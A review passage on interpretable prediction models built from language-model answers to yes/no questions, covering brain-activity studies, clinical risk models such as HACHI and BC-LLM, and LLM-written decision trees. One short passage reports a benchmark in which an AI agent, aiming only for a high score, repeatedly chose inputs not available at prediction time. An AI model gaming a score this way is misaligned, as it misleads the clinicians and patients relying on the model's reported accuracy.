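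A transparent model makes part of this work unnecessary. The table shows whether the predicted risk falls above a heart rate of 170, so nobody has to infer it from queries. But querying the model cannot reveal whether that drop comes from better treatment or from a handful of unusual patients, because that depends on what happened at the hospital.

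## 2023 to 2026: yes/no questions as the features of a model

GPT-4o often failed to work out hidden rules from examples, but answering a simple question about a short text is much easier. From 2023, researchers had language models answer a fixed set of yes/no questions about each text, then used a weighted sum of the answers to make the prediction.

### One note, three questions

Suppose an emergency note reads: "Four-year-old fell off swing. Out for about ten seconds per mother. Vomited once in car. Now alert and playing." A language model answers three yes/no questions about the note, and a program multiplies each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight. The weights here are invented.

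| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the child lose consciousness? | Yes (1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Has the child vomited? | Yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Is the child behaving normally now? | Yes (1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With a constant of −4, the total is −2.8, which is a risk of about 6%.

A language model can recognise the loss of consciousness in almost any wording, whereas a dictionary of scored phrases would need an entry for "out for about ten seconds". But if the language model answered "no" by mistake, the total would fall to −4.3 and the risk to about 1%, and a reader could not spot the error from the sum alone.

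### From labelled concepts to questions

The two-step design comes from work on images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), a neural network first detects named concepts in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and a second step grades the arthritis from those concepts alone. A radiologist can correct a concept and see how the grade changes. The models were about as accurate as networks that grade the X-ray directly, and correcting wrong concepts made their grades more accurate. However, the training images needed concept labels as well as grades.

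Language models removed the need for most of that labelling for text. For *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Flan-T5, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, answered them without any training on the task. Logistic regression then combined the answers. For three other tasks, including predicting death in hospital, the questions were about the ten most common diagnosis codes.

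On two of those three tasks, the answers predicted about as well as the recorded codes or better. They did worse than a fine-tuned BERT and a word-count model with 30,000 words. When McInerney and colleagues limited the word-count model to 100 words, the answers predicted better on every task. So a short model gets more information from the questions than from word counts, but a long list of words still contains information that the questions miss.

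*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model propose the concepts too, so no person has to write the questions. After each round of fitting, the language model reads the texts with the largest errors and suggests concepts that might explain the errors. Each concept can have more than two values, and a linear layer takes a weighted sum of them. The method needs several GPT-4 queries per text. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), this limited its tests to about 250 texts from each dataset.

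### Question-answering embeddings

Benara and colleagues turned the idea into a general method called QA-Emb, for question-answering embeddings. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes hundreds of candidate questions. Some prompts ask it to draw on neuroscience, and others show it sample texts.
2. Smaller language models answer every question for every text, which gives each text a list of ones and zeros.
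3. A sparse regression called the elastic net, a mixture of ridge regression and the lasso, sets the weights of unhelpful questions to zero.
4. Ridge regression fits the final weights for the questions that remain.

Two later methods, BC-LLM and HACHI, search for better questions while fitting the model instead of pruning one long list.

The main test was predicting brain activity. Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which recorded activity in about 100,000 voxels of each brain. For each word, the language models answered 674 questions about the ten words leading up to it. The researchers then predicted the scans for two stories they had not used to fit the regression.

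The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 26% higher than the correlation for Eng1000, an established readable model with 985 features that record how often words occur near each other. It was 5% higher than for BERT's embeddings and 7% lower than for the best embeddings from LLaMA, a family of larger language models. All these correlations are low, as they were for Aug-Linear, so the absolute differences are small, with a gain over BERT of about 0.005.

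The elastic net could cut the list to 29 questions. For one of the three listeners, the short model's correlation was 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. The full set of questions reached about 0.14 for the same listener, so the short model was somewhat less accurate, but a person can read all of it in a minute. The questions with the largest weights are about scepticism or disbelief, dialogue, and relationships between people.

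Even a list of 29 questions needs careful reading. The last two are nearly identical: "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?" Ridge regression divides an effect between overlapping features, so each question looks unimportant, and a reader who ranked the questions by weight would miss that places may matter as much as dialogue.

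### Thirty-five questions and a dispute about them

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, started from 606 questions and kept 35 that the selection procedure chose consistently. The 35-question model predicted 12% better than LLaMA's embeddings across the original three listeners and five new ones, whereas the earlier model had done 7% worse. One likely reason is that the new listeners had only five hours of data each, and a model with 35 features needs less data than one with thousands. With only five training stories per listener, its advantage grew to 43%.

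A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts that the 35 questions perform about as well as LLaMA, but not that they perform better. LLaMA clearly did better for one of the three original listeners, and the questions' lead for another disappeared when the analysis used all the voxels instead of a compressed version. LLaMA also received only ten words of context. The reviewer estimates that the 43% lead is a difference of about 0.01 in correlation, and notes that the 35 questions were selected using all the training stories. These points support a rough tie, which is still impressive for a model that fits on one page.

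Singh, Antonello and colleagues also tested whether a voxel's weights predict how it responds to new text. For example, a voxel with a large weight for "Does the input mention a specific location?" should respond to text about locations. They wrote stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question and scanned one listener for about two hours, reusing some earlier scans. The average correlation between the responses and the weights was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels. In that 1%, the match was statistically significant for eight of the 35 questions. These results support some of the weight maps, but not all of them.

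The review raises a more basic objection. A model with the features "place" and "time" makes exactly the same predictions as one with the features "place plus time" and "place minus time", suitably scaled, but the two models have different weights. Good predictions therefore cannot show that the brain itself organises language by these questions. The weights describe brain activity in terms that suit the researcher. This matters less in a hospital, because a doctor wants to follow the calculation and doesn't need the questions to match how the body works.

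### One call per question

Asking every question about every text is expensive. The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word snippets, so 674 questions require roughly 104 million answers.

Benara and colleagues reduced the computation needed by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. They gave RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, 674 outputs and trained it on the larger model's answers, so that it could answer all the questions in one pass. Its answers matched the larger model's 88.5% of the time on new stories, and the correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. When it gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers, the correlation was 0.113.

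The 88.5% match rate is limited evidence of accuracy, because most questions probably have the answer "no" for most ten-word snippets, and a program that always answered "no" might also match fairly often. The errors hardly affected prediction because each prediction draws on hundreds of answers about many snippets, and individual errors tend to cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way when a prediction uses only three answers about one patient's note. If errors were independent, an error rate of 11.5% would leave about 31% of patients with at least one wrong answer.

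Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) build all the concept labels with a small language model instead of a large one. Either way, the system needs less computation but is no more transparent.

### Thousands of questions in levels

Reading the answers also takes time, because general tasks such as searching documents need far more questions than the brain study did. Benara and colleagues used 2,000 questions for one search test and still scored only 0.45, against 0.77 for a standard keyword method, on a scale where 1 means the right document always comes first. Combining the two methods gave 0.80.

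Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged questions in levels. They sorted 6.8 million texts into broad clusters and then repeatedly divided each cluster into five. For each cluster, a language model wrote questions whose answer should be yes for its texts and no for others. The second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. Each detailed question has a broader "parent" question, and any text that gets a yes on the detailed question should also get a yes on the parent.

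To explain why two texts are similar, the system lists the questions answered "yes" for both. It can shorten the list by replacing detailed questions with their broader parent questions, since several may share a parent. The third level performed almost as well as the fourth, with far fewer questions to read. When only a few questions were allowed, broad ones worked better than a random selection of detailed ones.

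Replacing questions shortens the explanation, but the similarity score still depends on the detailed answers, so the shorter list can leave out what made the difference. The answers are also indirect, because a regression predicts each one from an opaque embedding. Performance was best when a probability above 0.3 counted as "yes", but Oda and colleagues warn that a low threshold can produce "yes" answers where a person would say "no".

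### When the answers are wrong

The main weakness of question features is that the language model can answer the questions wrongly. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 datasets, each with known answers to one yes/no question, such as whether a text is spam, contains irony, or describes people who need shelter. Average accuracy was fairly high but varied greatly between questions.

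Accuracy was lowest for "Is the input about math research?", at close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts that should have received a "no" came from other technical fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and formulas. The language models answered "yes" to most of them, so the feature in effect measured whether a text looked mathematical. Such a feature could still improve a regression's predictions and receive a large weight, which would lead the reader to a false conclusion about math research. Good predictions therefore don't show that the answers are correct.

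These texts averaged over 50 words and some had more than 1,000, so the questions were harder to answer than those in the brain study. Clinical notes are often long too, and the usual way of handling length adds another source of error. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a program splits each record into chunks, asks the question about each one, and records "yes" if any answer is "yes". If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 2% of chunks, a ten-chunk record would get a false "yes" about 18% of the time. Patients with long records are often sicker, so these errors could make a question look more predictive than it is.

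Using several language models helps somewhat. In the brain study, the correlation was 0.105 with answers from Mistral, 0.112 with LLaMA-3, 0.114 with LLaMA-3 when the prompt included examples, and 0.116 with the average of all three. Similar scores don't show that the models gave the same answers, since different errors can reduce accuracy by the same amount.

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings of words with people's. Four models rated how strongly each of 65 properties, such as colour or pleasantness, applies to each of 535 words. The individual models' ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.61 to 0.74, and the average of the four correlated at 0.77. Averaging reduces errors that only one model makes, but not those the models share. For example, in a later test with words in sentences, the combined ratings were about one point lower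 than people's on a scale of 0 to 6. People also disagreed considerably with one another, so some questions have no clear right answer.

### How soft answers leak the outcome

A language model's answer can be hard, meaning 1 or 0, or soft, meaning a probability. McInerney and colleagues computed the soft answer as

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability the language model gives to each word as its next word. This has an obvious advantage. If a note says a child "may have blacked out", an answer of 0.6 is more accurate than either 1 or 0.

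But a soft answer can also carry information unrelated to the question. Suppose two notes both state that a child vomited once, and one also describes an urgent transfer to intensive care. The language model might give a probability of 0.99 for the note with the transfer and 0.93 for the other. If severe cases tend to get slightly higher probabilities, the regression can put a weight of 20 on vomiting, so that the difference of 0.06 adds 1.2 to the total. The prediction improves, but the regression now uses "vomiting" as a hidden measure of severity. Hard answers leave little room for this, because three of them allow only eight different totals, while three soft answers allow almost any number.

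Researchers call this concept leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) describes a test for it in image models. Removing most concepts should greatly reduce accuracy, because one concept rarely predicts the outcome well. If accuracy hardly falls, the remaining concepts probably carry hidden information.

The CHiLL results show how much soft answers can matter. The table gives the drop in AUC when hard answers replaced them.

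| Task | Ten diagnosis questions | With two broader questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying types of illness | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Death in hospital | 0.052 | 0.088 |

McInerney and colleagues attribute the benefit of soft answers to better handling of uncertainty. That may explain most of the benefit, but the last row suggests some leakage as well. One of the added questions was whether the condition is life-threatening. The probability of a yes to that question is close to a direct forecast of death, and rounding it to yes or no discards that forecast.

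Hard answers can leak too if the question restates the outcome. McInerney and colleagues give the example "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts death. The sum would be easy to read, but the language model would have made the prediction in answering the question, and readers couldn't see how.

Narain and colleagues come close to this. Their model identifies which of 1,953 intensive-care patients had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure. Adding a language model's answers about the clinical notes improved performance by 8 to 10%, and they argue that the notes reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labels. However, one of these answers is an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, and the expert who assigned the labels had read the patients' notes and scan reports. Some of the gain may come from the language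 model repeating the expert's judgement. Repeating that judgement could be useful for sorting old records, but it explains little about how to recognise ARDS.

### Checking the answers

In a question model, unlike in Aug-Linear, an opaque model supplies every input to the sum, so it matters a lot whether anyone can check the answers. Nobody will check 104 million answers, but a doctor can check three, or even the 105 about an X-ray report if only a few of them affect the result.

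In one case, the model built by McInerney and colleagues predicted edema, or fluid in the lungs, for a report labelled as not having it. The radiologist checked the answers that had contributed most against the report and concluded that the label was wrong. The weights also showed that a sign of a collapsed lung lowered the predicted chance of atelectasis (partial collapse), even though a collapsed lung can cause it. The researchers suspect that radiologists who find a collapsed lung often don't report atelectasis, which is less dangerous. As with asthma and pneumonia, a specialist could spot the fault because the feature had a medical meaning.

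For a model to be transparent, people must also be able to see how it combines the answers. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) uses one language model to turn admission notes into answers to 50 questions, about the patient's age and medications for example, and fine-tunes another on those answers to predict death in intensive care. Its best AUCs were 0.860 and 0.869 with two different question-answering models, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 for models trained on the full notes. A hospital can see what information the model uses and can remove a question about, say, the patient's occupation, but the model is still opaque because the hospital can't see how the answers lead to the prediction.

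McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers staff can verify in the record, such as whether the heart is enlarged, over questions that call for a forecast. They also warn that clinicians may accept the answers without checking them, especially when the explanation makes medical sense.

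## 2024 to 2026: searching for the right questions, with statistical checks and clinicians

Predictions will be poor if nobody asks the language model the question that matters, even if it answers every other question correctly. A longer list of questions doesn't solve this, because the possible questions are endless. "Does the patient smoke?" could also be "Has the patient quit smoking?", "Is the patient trying to quit?" or "Does the patient use any addictive substance?", and each might predict the outcome differently. BC-LLM and HACHI, two methods by largely the same researchers, start with a short list and keep revising it. BC-LLM uses a statistical test to decide on each change. HACHI adds clinicians, who read the fitted model and help rewrite the language model's instructions.

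### Replacing one question at a time

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, introduced BC-LLM. The modeller fixes the number of questions, often around five. The language model first lists keyphrases for each case, such as "diabetes", and a regression finds the ones that best predict the outcome. The language model turns these into a first set of questions. The program then repeats five steps:

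1. Drop one question from the set.
2. Take a random half of the cases and find the keyphrases that add most to what the remaining questions already predict.
3. Show the language model these keyphrases and ask for about ten candidate questions, each with a probability that it belongs in the model.
4. Have the language model answer all the candidates for every case.
5. Pick one candidate, compare it with the dropped question on the other half of the cases, and accept or reject it.

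If "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" are among the top keyphrases, for example, the language model might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4. The instructions rule out questions that join two unrelated ideas, questions that almost everyone would answer the same way, and near-copies of questions already in the set. In the experiments, the program went through the whole set of questions about five times.

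### When to accept a new question

The last step is a Metropolis step, a standard way for Bayesian statisticians to explore a set of possibilities too large to list. The program always accepts a candidate that predicts the held-out half better than the old question, and sometimes accepts one that predicts it worse:

chance of accepting = min(1, L(new) / L(old))

L is the probability that a model gives to the actual outcomes in the held-out half, after learning its weights from the half the language model saw.

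Suppose the held-out half has three patients. With the old question, the model gives their actual outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so L is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. With the new question, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so L is 0.12. The ratio is 0.12/0.21, so the program accepts the new question 57% of the time. If the questions were swapped, the ratio would be 1.75 and the program would always accept the new one.

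Accepting some worse questions lets the search move on from a set of questions that it can't improve by replacing just one. It also means that how often a question is in the model during the search indicates how strongly the data support it. But with a realistic number of patients, the program almost never accepts a clearly worse question. If a candidate question lowers the probability the model gives each patient's actual outcome by 2%, and there are 500 held-out patients, the ratio of the new likelihood to the old is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

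With ten candidates, the program draws one at random, favouring those with a high L and a high probability from the language model. It then uses a longer version of the ratio that accounts for this draw.

Feng and colleagues considered two simpler designs. In one, the language model proposes questions without seeing any data. The search would still be valid, but most of the questions would be irrelevant, and the language model would have to answer each one for every case before the program could reject it.

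In the other, the language model sees all the data. The full Metropolis formula also divides by how likely the method is to propose each question, so that a question isn't favored just because it is proposed often. Suppose the data make a candidate three times as probable as the old question, and the language model, having read the same data, is three times as likely to propose it. The two factors cancel, the ratio is 1, and the program accepts every such proposal. This would be fine if the language model weighed evidence perfectly, but GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples in tests by Geng and colleagues, and no unseen data would be left for finding its mistakes. Splitting the data gives the language model enough to make useful suggestions and keeps the rest for checking them.

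### What the theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough cases, BC-LLM spends almost all its time at the best set of questions, even if the language model's stated probabilities are wrong or inconsistent. This is because the chance of leaving the best set for a worse one shrinks exponentially as cases are added, as the example with 500 patients illustrates.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the language model has at least some fixed chance of proposing a missing question from the best set, whatever questions are in the current set. If it never proposes asking how a child walks, no amount of data will add that question to the predictive model. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026), which studies a similar search for hidden rules, calls this limit a "proposal bottleneck".

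The theorem also assumes that one set of questions is better than all others by a clear margin. Near-synonyms can violate this assumption, because "smokes" and "has ever smoked" get the same answer for most patients. The best set is defined using the language model's answers, so the proof doesn't rule out choosing a question that the model consistently misreads. The theorem describes a search that has run long enough to converge, and five passes may not be enough.

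### Birds, clinical notes and readmissions

The largest experiment used photographs of 200 bird species in 37 families. Each task was to tell apart the species within one family. GPT-4o-mini proposed and answered the questions without being told that the labels were bird species. The table gives averages over the 37 tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.874 |
| ResNet, an opaque image network | 66.4% | 0.853 |
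| Features chosen and labelled by people | 65.8% | 0.835 |
| Questions written once from the keyphrases | 64.0% | 0.810 |
| 370 questions written without the keyphrases | 55.5% | 0.759 |
| Questions added to fix earlier errors | 53.8% | 0.722 |

The margins of error on accuracy are about five to eight percentage points, so BC-LLM's lead over ResNet is weak evidence that it is better. ResNet was also at a disadvantage because each task had few photographs and the researchers retrained only its last layer. BC-LLM's lead over the list of 370 questions is more convincing. BC-LLM tried at most about 250 candidates per task, fewer than the list contained, so it did better because its questions were better chosen.

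With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the language model instead, BC-LLM's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 58.3% for writing the questions once and 64.0% for adding questions to fix errors. The ranking of the two simpler methods reversed, while BC-LLM's accuracy barely changed, which suggests that its checks make it less dependent on which language model is used.

A second experiment tested whether BC-LLM finds the right questions. The researchers took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient: drinking, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 training notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that had been given the five true questions. It remained unsure which of several smoking questions was the right one. This uncertainty was appropriate because those questions have nearly the same answer for each note. The task was easier than most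 real ones because each fact had a weight of at least 4 in either direction, enough to multiply or divide the odds of the outcome by about 55.

The third experiment addressed a real hospital problem. A data science team had a model that used laboratory values and similar measurements to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, but its AUC was only 0.60. Feng and colleagues kept its prediction as one input and used BC-LLM to add four questions about the discharge notes of 1,000 patients. On 500 other patients, the AUC rose to 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.70. The two other ways of finding questions reached 0.59. The improvement is plausible, but 500 patients are too few to establish it.

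Four clinicians rated the relevance of every model's inputs on a scale of 1 to 3, without being told which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked that some questions concerned things a hospital can change, such as whether it had scheduled follow-up appointments. The blinding was imperfect because inputs from the original model, such as "What are the patient's lab results for Glucose?", were worded differently from the yes/no questions. High ratings show only that a question fits what clinicians already believe. A link between appointments and readmission doesn't prove that scheduling more appointments would reduce readmissions.

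BC-LLM's predictions are also harder to follow than those of a single four-question model, because the program keeps up to 20 versions of the model from the end of the search and averages their predictions. In the readmission study, these versions drew on ten different questions. History of drug use appeared in 76% of the versions and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. These percentages help show which questions are uncertain, but a doctor checking one prediction would have to work through every version.

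### HACHI: clinicians between rounds

HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) is the method used to build the five-question head-injury model. Feng and colleagues simplified BC-LLM so that it runs two to three times as fast. HACHI replaces a question only when a candidate gives a higher AUC on held-out cases. It produces a single weighted sum, which is easier to use than an average of 20, but BC-LLM's theorem no longer applies.

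After each complete search, clinicians and data scientists review the result on a web page. It shows the questions and weights, the language model's answers for each patient, and the patients whose outcomes the predictive model got wrong. The team then changes the instructions, the data or the selection procedure and runs the search again. Feng and colleagues argue that a team can't write perfect instructions at the start, because it learns what it wants by seeing what goes wrong. Each review took one to two hours. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), three or four rounds took less than eight hours, while the process often takes months.

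### Head injuries in four rounds

The head-injury team consisted of one paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They collected the notes of 400 children diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury and 400 controls from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) emergency departments in Oakland and Mission Bay. To avoid using information from after a scan, they took only the history and examination sections of the doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes time-stamped before the scan.

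| Round | What the team changed first | Questions and weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score 1.23, seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Removed children whose diagnosis or scan result was already known; required questions about the patient, not the note | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal coma score and aged two or over 1.50, convulsions 1.04, altered mental status 0.82, intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 |
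| 3 | Required each weight to point in the medically expected direction | Loss of consciousness 4.34, earlier mild brain injury 1.41, swelling at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two departments equal weight | Loss of consciousness 1.58; smaller weights for altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait | 0.91 |

The first model's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team, and reading the model explained part of it. One question was whether the note mentioned a coma score, which reflects how staff wrote the note more than the child's condition. Another, about a brain bleed, suggested that scan results had leaked into the notes. The team found that half of the patients concerned had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan result. In other cases, staff had added scan results to notes time-stamped before the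 scan. After the team removed these children, 304 cases remained, and the first model's AUC fell to 0.88. The later models scored below the original 0.92 but improved on 0.88.

In round 2, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, so the team had the program reject any question whose weight contradicted the language model's medical expectations. This makes the model more believable but can hide a useful warning. In the pneumonia data, the program would have rejected an asthma question under this rule. Other inputs might still have carried the same pattern, but nothing in the model would have alerted doctors to it.

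The round 3 model looked sensible and had a good overall score, but its AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three times as many patients, and loss of consciousness was a strong predictor there but not at Mission Bay. The difference made medical sense because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more severe and selected cases. Weighting the departments equally cut the coefficient for loss of consciousness from 4.34 to 1.58, so it multiplied the odds of injury by about five instead of about 77.

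In the published paper, the final model's AUC is 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay. In the preprint by Feng and colleagues, a model with identical weights has an AUC of 0.80 at Mission Bay. The improvement over 0.71 is probably real, but its size evidently depends on details of the evaluation.

### Leaks that a filter misses

Leakage means that a model uses information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. Automated searches are especially prone to it, because leaked information improves the score. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, had AI agents build models that predict deaths in hospital. Some of the available inputs, such as the length of the stay, aren't known until later. GPT-6 Astra chose such inputs in all ten runs when its only goal was a high score, but in none when it was explicitly told to predict at admission. A simple program that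 used no language model and just added whichever input helped most also chose such inputs.

An instruction or an automatic check can prevent leaks if the hospital knows when each input became available. The head-injury team already had such a check, but it failed to catch the leaks because the time stamps were correct while the notes contained results from elsewhere or from a later time. The team found the problem because "brain bleed" was one of only five questions and a doctor knew what it meant. They removed the patients rather than just the question, because "neurological event" might have carried some of the same information.

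Researchers can look for leaks in opaque models too, but it is harder to confirm that the leaks are gone. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) uses SHAP to find suspicious words in clinical notes and masks them before training. It acknowledges that another explanation method might pick different words, and that the masks could themselves become a signal. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician suspected that a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays was relying on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The clinician had a coding agent reduce this dependence, and performance on images without drains improved in every group tested. A clinician's knowledge can therefore improve an opaque model too, but here the clinician had to suspect the drains first, whereas every input to the head-injury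 model was listed.

Feng and colleagues describe HACHI's answers as yes or no, but in the round 1 prompt in their preprint, they ask the language model for a probability between 0 and 1. If the regression used these probabilities without rounding them, concept leakage was still possible, even with a short list of questions.

### The comparison with the PECARN rule

The language model also read the PECARN criteria from the same notes, and the resulting AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 for HACHI. Comparing these AUCs overstates the gap, because PECARN gives a single yes or no, and the AUC of such a rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. PECARN's were 94.2% and 55.6%, which average to 0.75. At a single cutoff, HACHI's final model had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 80.7%, which average to 0.86.

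HACHI's model flags fewer uninjured children than the PECARN criteria but misses more injured ones. Suppose 10,000 children arrive with head injuries and 1% of them have a brain injury. At these rates, HACHI's model would miss about nine of the 100 children with a brain injury and flag 1,900 of the others. The PECARN criteria would miss about six and flag 4,400. PECARN's designers wanted to miss almost nobody, and when doctors recorded the criteria themselves in the 2024 validation, the head rules missed two of 212 important injuries. A model that misses one injured child in 11 couldn't safely replace them. Feng and colleagues don't report how many children HACHI's model would clear if it had to catch 98% of brain injuries. Even at 91% sensitivity, the confidence interval for its specificity runs from 55% to 88%.

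Notes are also an unfair test of a bedside rule. PECARN requires details such as the height of a fall, which a hurried note may omit, whereas HACHI selected its questions because they worked well on these notes. HACHI could have the reverse problem if doctors answered its questions at the bedside. Its regression was fitted to answers to questions of the form "Does the note mention the patient having normal gait?", so "no" could mean that a child walked badly, that nobody recorded the child's gait, or that the child was too young to walk. A doctor examining the child would mean something different by "no", and the weights might no longer fit.

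Comparing HACHI with a model based on a single list of risk factors is a better test of whether the rounds helped. A model based on a list from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, had an AUC of 0.85. In the preprint, the list also included features that PECARN had once considered, and the AUC was 0.88. HACHI's AUC is therefore 0.03 to 0.06 higher, depending on the list.

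Because of the sampling, nearly half of the children in the data had a brain injury, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. This makes the predicted risks much too high, though it doesn't by itself bias sensitivity or specificity. To apply the model where 1% of children have a brain injury, a hospital would have to lower the constant in the sum by more than four.

### Kidney injury after surgery

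The second team, led on the medical side by an anaesthetist, predicted which general-surgery patients would develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within seven days of the operation. They used anaesthetists' pre-surgery notes on 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't, and fitted ten questions over three rounds.

In this case the clinician's main contribution was to notice that none of the questions covered the type of operation, which often matters more than the patient's characteristics. The first model's AUC was only 0.60, and all ten of its questions were about the patient because the default instructions had asked for patient characteristics. When the team also asked for surgical risks, the new questions covered high-risk, exploratory and minimally invasive surgery, and the AUC rose to 0.70.

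The team then worried that two doctors might answer a vague question such as "high-risk surgery" differently, so for round 3 they required examples in each question. "High-risk surgery" became "major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500mL". In the final model, chronic kidney disease (1.05) and major surgery (0.91) raise the predicted risk most, and minimally invasive surgery (−0.74) lowers it.

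The 1,600 patients had surgery between January 2016 and March 2024. The team also tested the models on patients from April to December 2024.

| Model | AUC, original period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30 questions from OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal model, an established risk score | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

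Results from the later patients confirm the large gain from asking about surgery, but not the smaller gain from precise wording, which Feng and colleagues credit for the rise from 0.70 to 0.73. Precise questions are still useful because different doctors are more likely to answer them the same way. In the later period, HACHI also beat the list of 30 questions while using a third as many.

The final model would still be poor at ruling patients out. In the original period, at a cutoff where it caught 92% of the kidney injuries, it cleared only 31% of patients without one. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to monitor more closely, since monitoring does less harm than a CT scan.

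### Repeated looks at the same patients

A held-out test is only fair if nobody uses its results to change the model. HACHI's web page shows the team the held-out score and the mistakes, and the team then changes the procedure and tests again. For example, they gave the two emergency departments equal weight because they had seen the low score at Mission Bay, and then reported a higher score there. Bao and colleagues avoid this problem by withholding a final set of patients and using it once, after the modelling agent can no longer change anything.

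The changes in the head-injury study had medical reasons, so its scores are probably only slightly too high. But the differences between 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 are too small to be meaningful after repeated checks on a few hundred children. The kidney study's evidence is stronger because it includes data from later patients, though they came from the same hospital system.

It is also unclear how much the results depend on the people involved. Running the automated search for longer did not significantly improve the score, which suggests that the clinicians' feedback supplied something the search could not find alone. But each study had only one team, and its members and the notes all came from UCSF. Feng and colleagues say a different team might have produced a different model or level of performance. UCSF says the researchers plan to test HACHI's models in real clinical settings.

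## 2025 to 2026: language models that write transparent models as code

A model built on yes/no questions usually needs a language model to answer them for every new case. Starting in 2025, researchers instead had language models write the predictor itself, as a tree or a short program that runs without them. Algorithms such as CART already produce short trees from data, so a language model is worth using only if it writes better ones, for example by using background knowledge of the subject.

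### Trees written from general knowledge

A language model can write a decision tree for predicting diabetes without any patient data, because its training text describes high glucose as a warning sign. Two methods from 2025 work this way. DirectZSDT prompts the language model for a complete tree, then has it convert the tree into Python code. StepZSDT grows a tree one split at a time, as CART does, but takes its estimates from the language model instead of data.

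*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared both with LLMT, the paper's own method from October 2026, which also uses a few labelled cases. It also included TabPFN, an opaque neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables. These are the average accuracies on eight datasets.

| Method | Labelled cases per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StepZSDT | 0 | 56.4% |
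| DirectZSDT | 0 | 62.6% |
| CART | 2 | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 67.6% |
| TabPFN | 2 | 74.8% |
| LLMT | 2 | 75.3% |

Without any training data, DirectZSDT did almost as well as CART, but its accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was 94.6% accurate at recognising species of iris and 50.4% accurate at grading brain tumours into two classes, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4 had memorized the iris data, and Qwen2.5, the language model that Qiu and colleagues used, may have been trained on them too.

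LLMT divides the work between the language model and the data:

1. The language model reads the names and descriptions of the columns, but no cases, and writes 10 or 15 one-condition rules, each with a confidence score of up to 10.
2. A program builds a tree from these rules. At each split it tries the rules with the highest confidence first and picks the one that best separates the labelled cases.
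3. The language model reads the conditions leading to each leaf and gives every possible label a probability. If a different label from the leaf's own gets more than 0.7, the program switches to it.

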